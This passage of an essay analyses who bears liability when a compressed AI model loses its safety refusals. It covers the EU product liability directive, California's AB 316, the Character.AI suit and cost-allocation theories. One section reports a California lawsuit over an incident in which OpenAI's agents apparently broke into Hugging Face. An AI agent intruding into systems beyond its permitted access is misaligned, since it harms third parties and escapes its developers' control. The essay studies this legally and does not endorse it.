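According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. A company that sells across Europe therefore has to check what each country's statute says and whether it is in force.

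The directive mostly prevents countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules, but it leaves them several choices that affect the €1 million. National law decides how the companies divide the loss, including an insolvent host's share, and whether a victim can claim for pain and suffering. Countries may set up funds for victims who cannot collect from anyone. Within limits, they may also remove the defence that lets a manufacturer escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A host could hardly use that defence for lost refusals, because researchers have already published on them and the test is the most advanced knowledge available, whether or not the host has read it.

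The date of a change can also affect which rules apply. A chatbot that reached the market in October 2026 falls under the 1985 rules, which did not clearly cover software. But the new directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, so compressing the chatbot's model in 2027 could bring it under the new rules.

### California's AB 316

A narrower California law, in force since 1 January 2026, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill responded to a concern that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blame to systems that behave unpredictably, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

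As introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) covered only those who had developed or used the AI. The final version added the word "modified", so it plainly includes a host that rounds another company's model weights.

AB 316 removes the excuse that Nissenbaum called blaming the computer, but it does little about the problem of many hands. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". In the example, the host can still blame the developer for inadequate safety training, and the developer can blame the host for careless rounding, but no defendant can assign any of the fault to the model.

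The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", though its limits may be hard to determine. A defendant cannot argue that the model acted on its own, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. The two arguments could sound much the same to a jury, but the second raises the useful question of what the company tested.

### Claims against a supplier: *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

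An American court came close to deciding what the supplier of an AI model owes. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, its founders and Google in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app, died by suicide.

In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed, including the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that this claim survived because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design, given the app's maker access to essential infrastructure and "substantially participated" in integrating its models. At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true. Google denied them and said it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's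 Suicide* reports.

The parties then agreed to settle. In January 2026 the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. No court decided whether Google was liable or how the defendants should share the loss.

The ruling is also a weak guide for ordinary suppliers because Google and Character AI had unusually close ties. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog, the technology began inside Google, which later licensed it, rehired key engineers and provided cloud services. A developer that publishes weights and never hears from the chatbot's builder has a much better argument that it did not participate. A host that prepares a 4-bit copy for one customer's chatbot more closely resembles Google as Garcia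 described it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack in July in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). Bonta called the attack a "predictable result" of the company's culture and one of 80 known incidents (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. No court has ruled on the allegations.

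Bonta also rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines", and AB 316 is based on the same view. That law refers to harm to the plaintiff, so OpenAI could dispute whether it applies when the state sues on the public's behalf. The suit names the company and blames its culture, but doesn't identify which groups inside OpenAI designed the test, contained the agents or should have stopped them.

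### Where the loss should fall

Legal scholars have long argued that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, an idea that Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose a refusal test costs the host €2,000 and would almost eliminate a 2 per cent chance of the €1 million loss. The test saves about €20,000 on average, ten times its cost. If the developer or builder would have to spend far more to learn the same thing, the host should bear the loss, because that gives it a reason to run the test.

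That reasoning fails if the host has only €50,000. It cannot lose more than it owns, so skipping the test costs it on average 0.02 × €50,000 = €1,000, which is less than the price of the test. A poor company may therefore ignore a danger that a rich one would pay to remove. Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer charged more for untested copies. It would also help if the builder refused to buy untested copies, which it has more reason to do if it will be liable for the host's share. Courts may also find it difficult to decide who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, because every test looks obvious once they know which answer was dangerous.

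Another approach is to hold each party responsible for what it controls. *Responsibility follows control*, a post on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that developers should answer for training and release, distributors for where a file came from and whether it is intact, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. By the same logic, a host should answer for how it rounds the weights. This is fairer than making the nearest or richest company pay, and it matches how engineers already divide the work.

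But several companies usually control something relevant, and the principle does not determine how much each should pay. A company with control may also lack relevant knowledge. According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary, Cobbe, Veale and Singh warn that developers often cannot predict how others will use a general model, while the companies closest to the users often cannot influence its design. An injured user would find it even harder to work out who controlled the cache format.

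The third solution is to make one party pay first and then recover the money from the others. Britain does this for self-driving cars, where the insurer compensates the victim and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. For a chatbot, the natural choice is the application builder, because the user knows its name. The user gets compensated without having to understand the supply chain, and the companies settle among themselves whether a change such as quantization caused the harm.

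But the builder may be the weakest company in the chain. It has to pay €1 million at once and then try to recover the money from an insolvent host and a developer whose standard terms exclude liability. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company's position and market power affect whether it can obtain a remedy. The paper also distinguishes compensation from repair, which matters here because paying the user does not take the 4-bit copy offline.

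These theories conflict less if we apply them to separate questions. Designating one party is the best way to settle who should pay the user. Who should bear the loss in the end is better decided by who had control and who could have prevented the harm cheaply, which in the example is mainly the host. The EU directive comes fairly close to this combination, except that it lets the user choose which company to sue. That is better than designating a single payer, because the builder could be the one that goes bankrupt.

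### Open models and small modifiers

Heavy liability could stop developers from publishing model weights, because a developer who gives weights away cannot charge each user a little to cover future claims. The Drupal founder adds in his essay that rules only the largest laboratories can meet may protect those laboratories from competition without making anyone safer.

The directive partly addresses this by exempting free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a 4-bit copy for free should be exempt. If a company builds that copy into a commercial product, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for defects in the copy. This seems right because the company profits from the product and can run the refusal test before selling it.

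The exemption is less certain for a business that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services, because supplying something free of charge can still be a commercial activity. It is also less certain for the many open-weight models whose licences restrict their use, because the directive describes software that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute.

Small commercial firms also get some protection. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product may agree by contract to waive its right to recover money from that company if the software proves defective. The waiver binds only the two companies, so the user can still sue either. If the host were small and the builder had signed a waiver, the builder would bear the host's €500,000 even if the host were solvent. The waiver makes it easier to start a hosting business but removes much of the host's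 reason to test. Before signing one, a builder should insist on seeing refusal results for every copy.

### Why courts seldom compare teams

If one company employs the training, compression and deployment teams, the user sues that company. Employers generally have to pay for harm that employees cause through carelessness at work, and under the EU directive the company itself is the manufacturer. If the user is awarded €1 million, the company owes all of it, and the court has no reason to decide whether the compression team deserves 20 or 50 per cent of the blame. The jury in *Benavides* likewise assigned Tesla a single percentage of the blame, without dividing it among the people who designed, tested and advertised Autopilot.

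Employers could sometimes try to recover the money from the employee at fault, but many countries restrict this when the employee was merely careless, and few engineers could pay such a sum. Plaintiffs can sometimes sue individuals directly. In *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Duffy reports that the settlement with Garcia covered Character.AI's two founders, whom she had sued personally. However, they had started the company, so their position was very different from that of an engineer who rounds weights.

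Court decisions therefore offer little guidance on what one team owes another. A company could copy the courts by charging each team a share of the damages, but that would give the compression team a reason to hide poor results from refusal tests. Paying the damages centrally and giving the compression team a budget for testing would work better, since the company is liable for every copy the team hands over.
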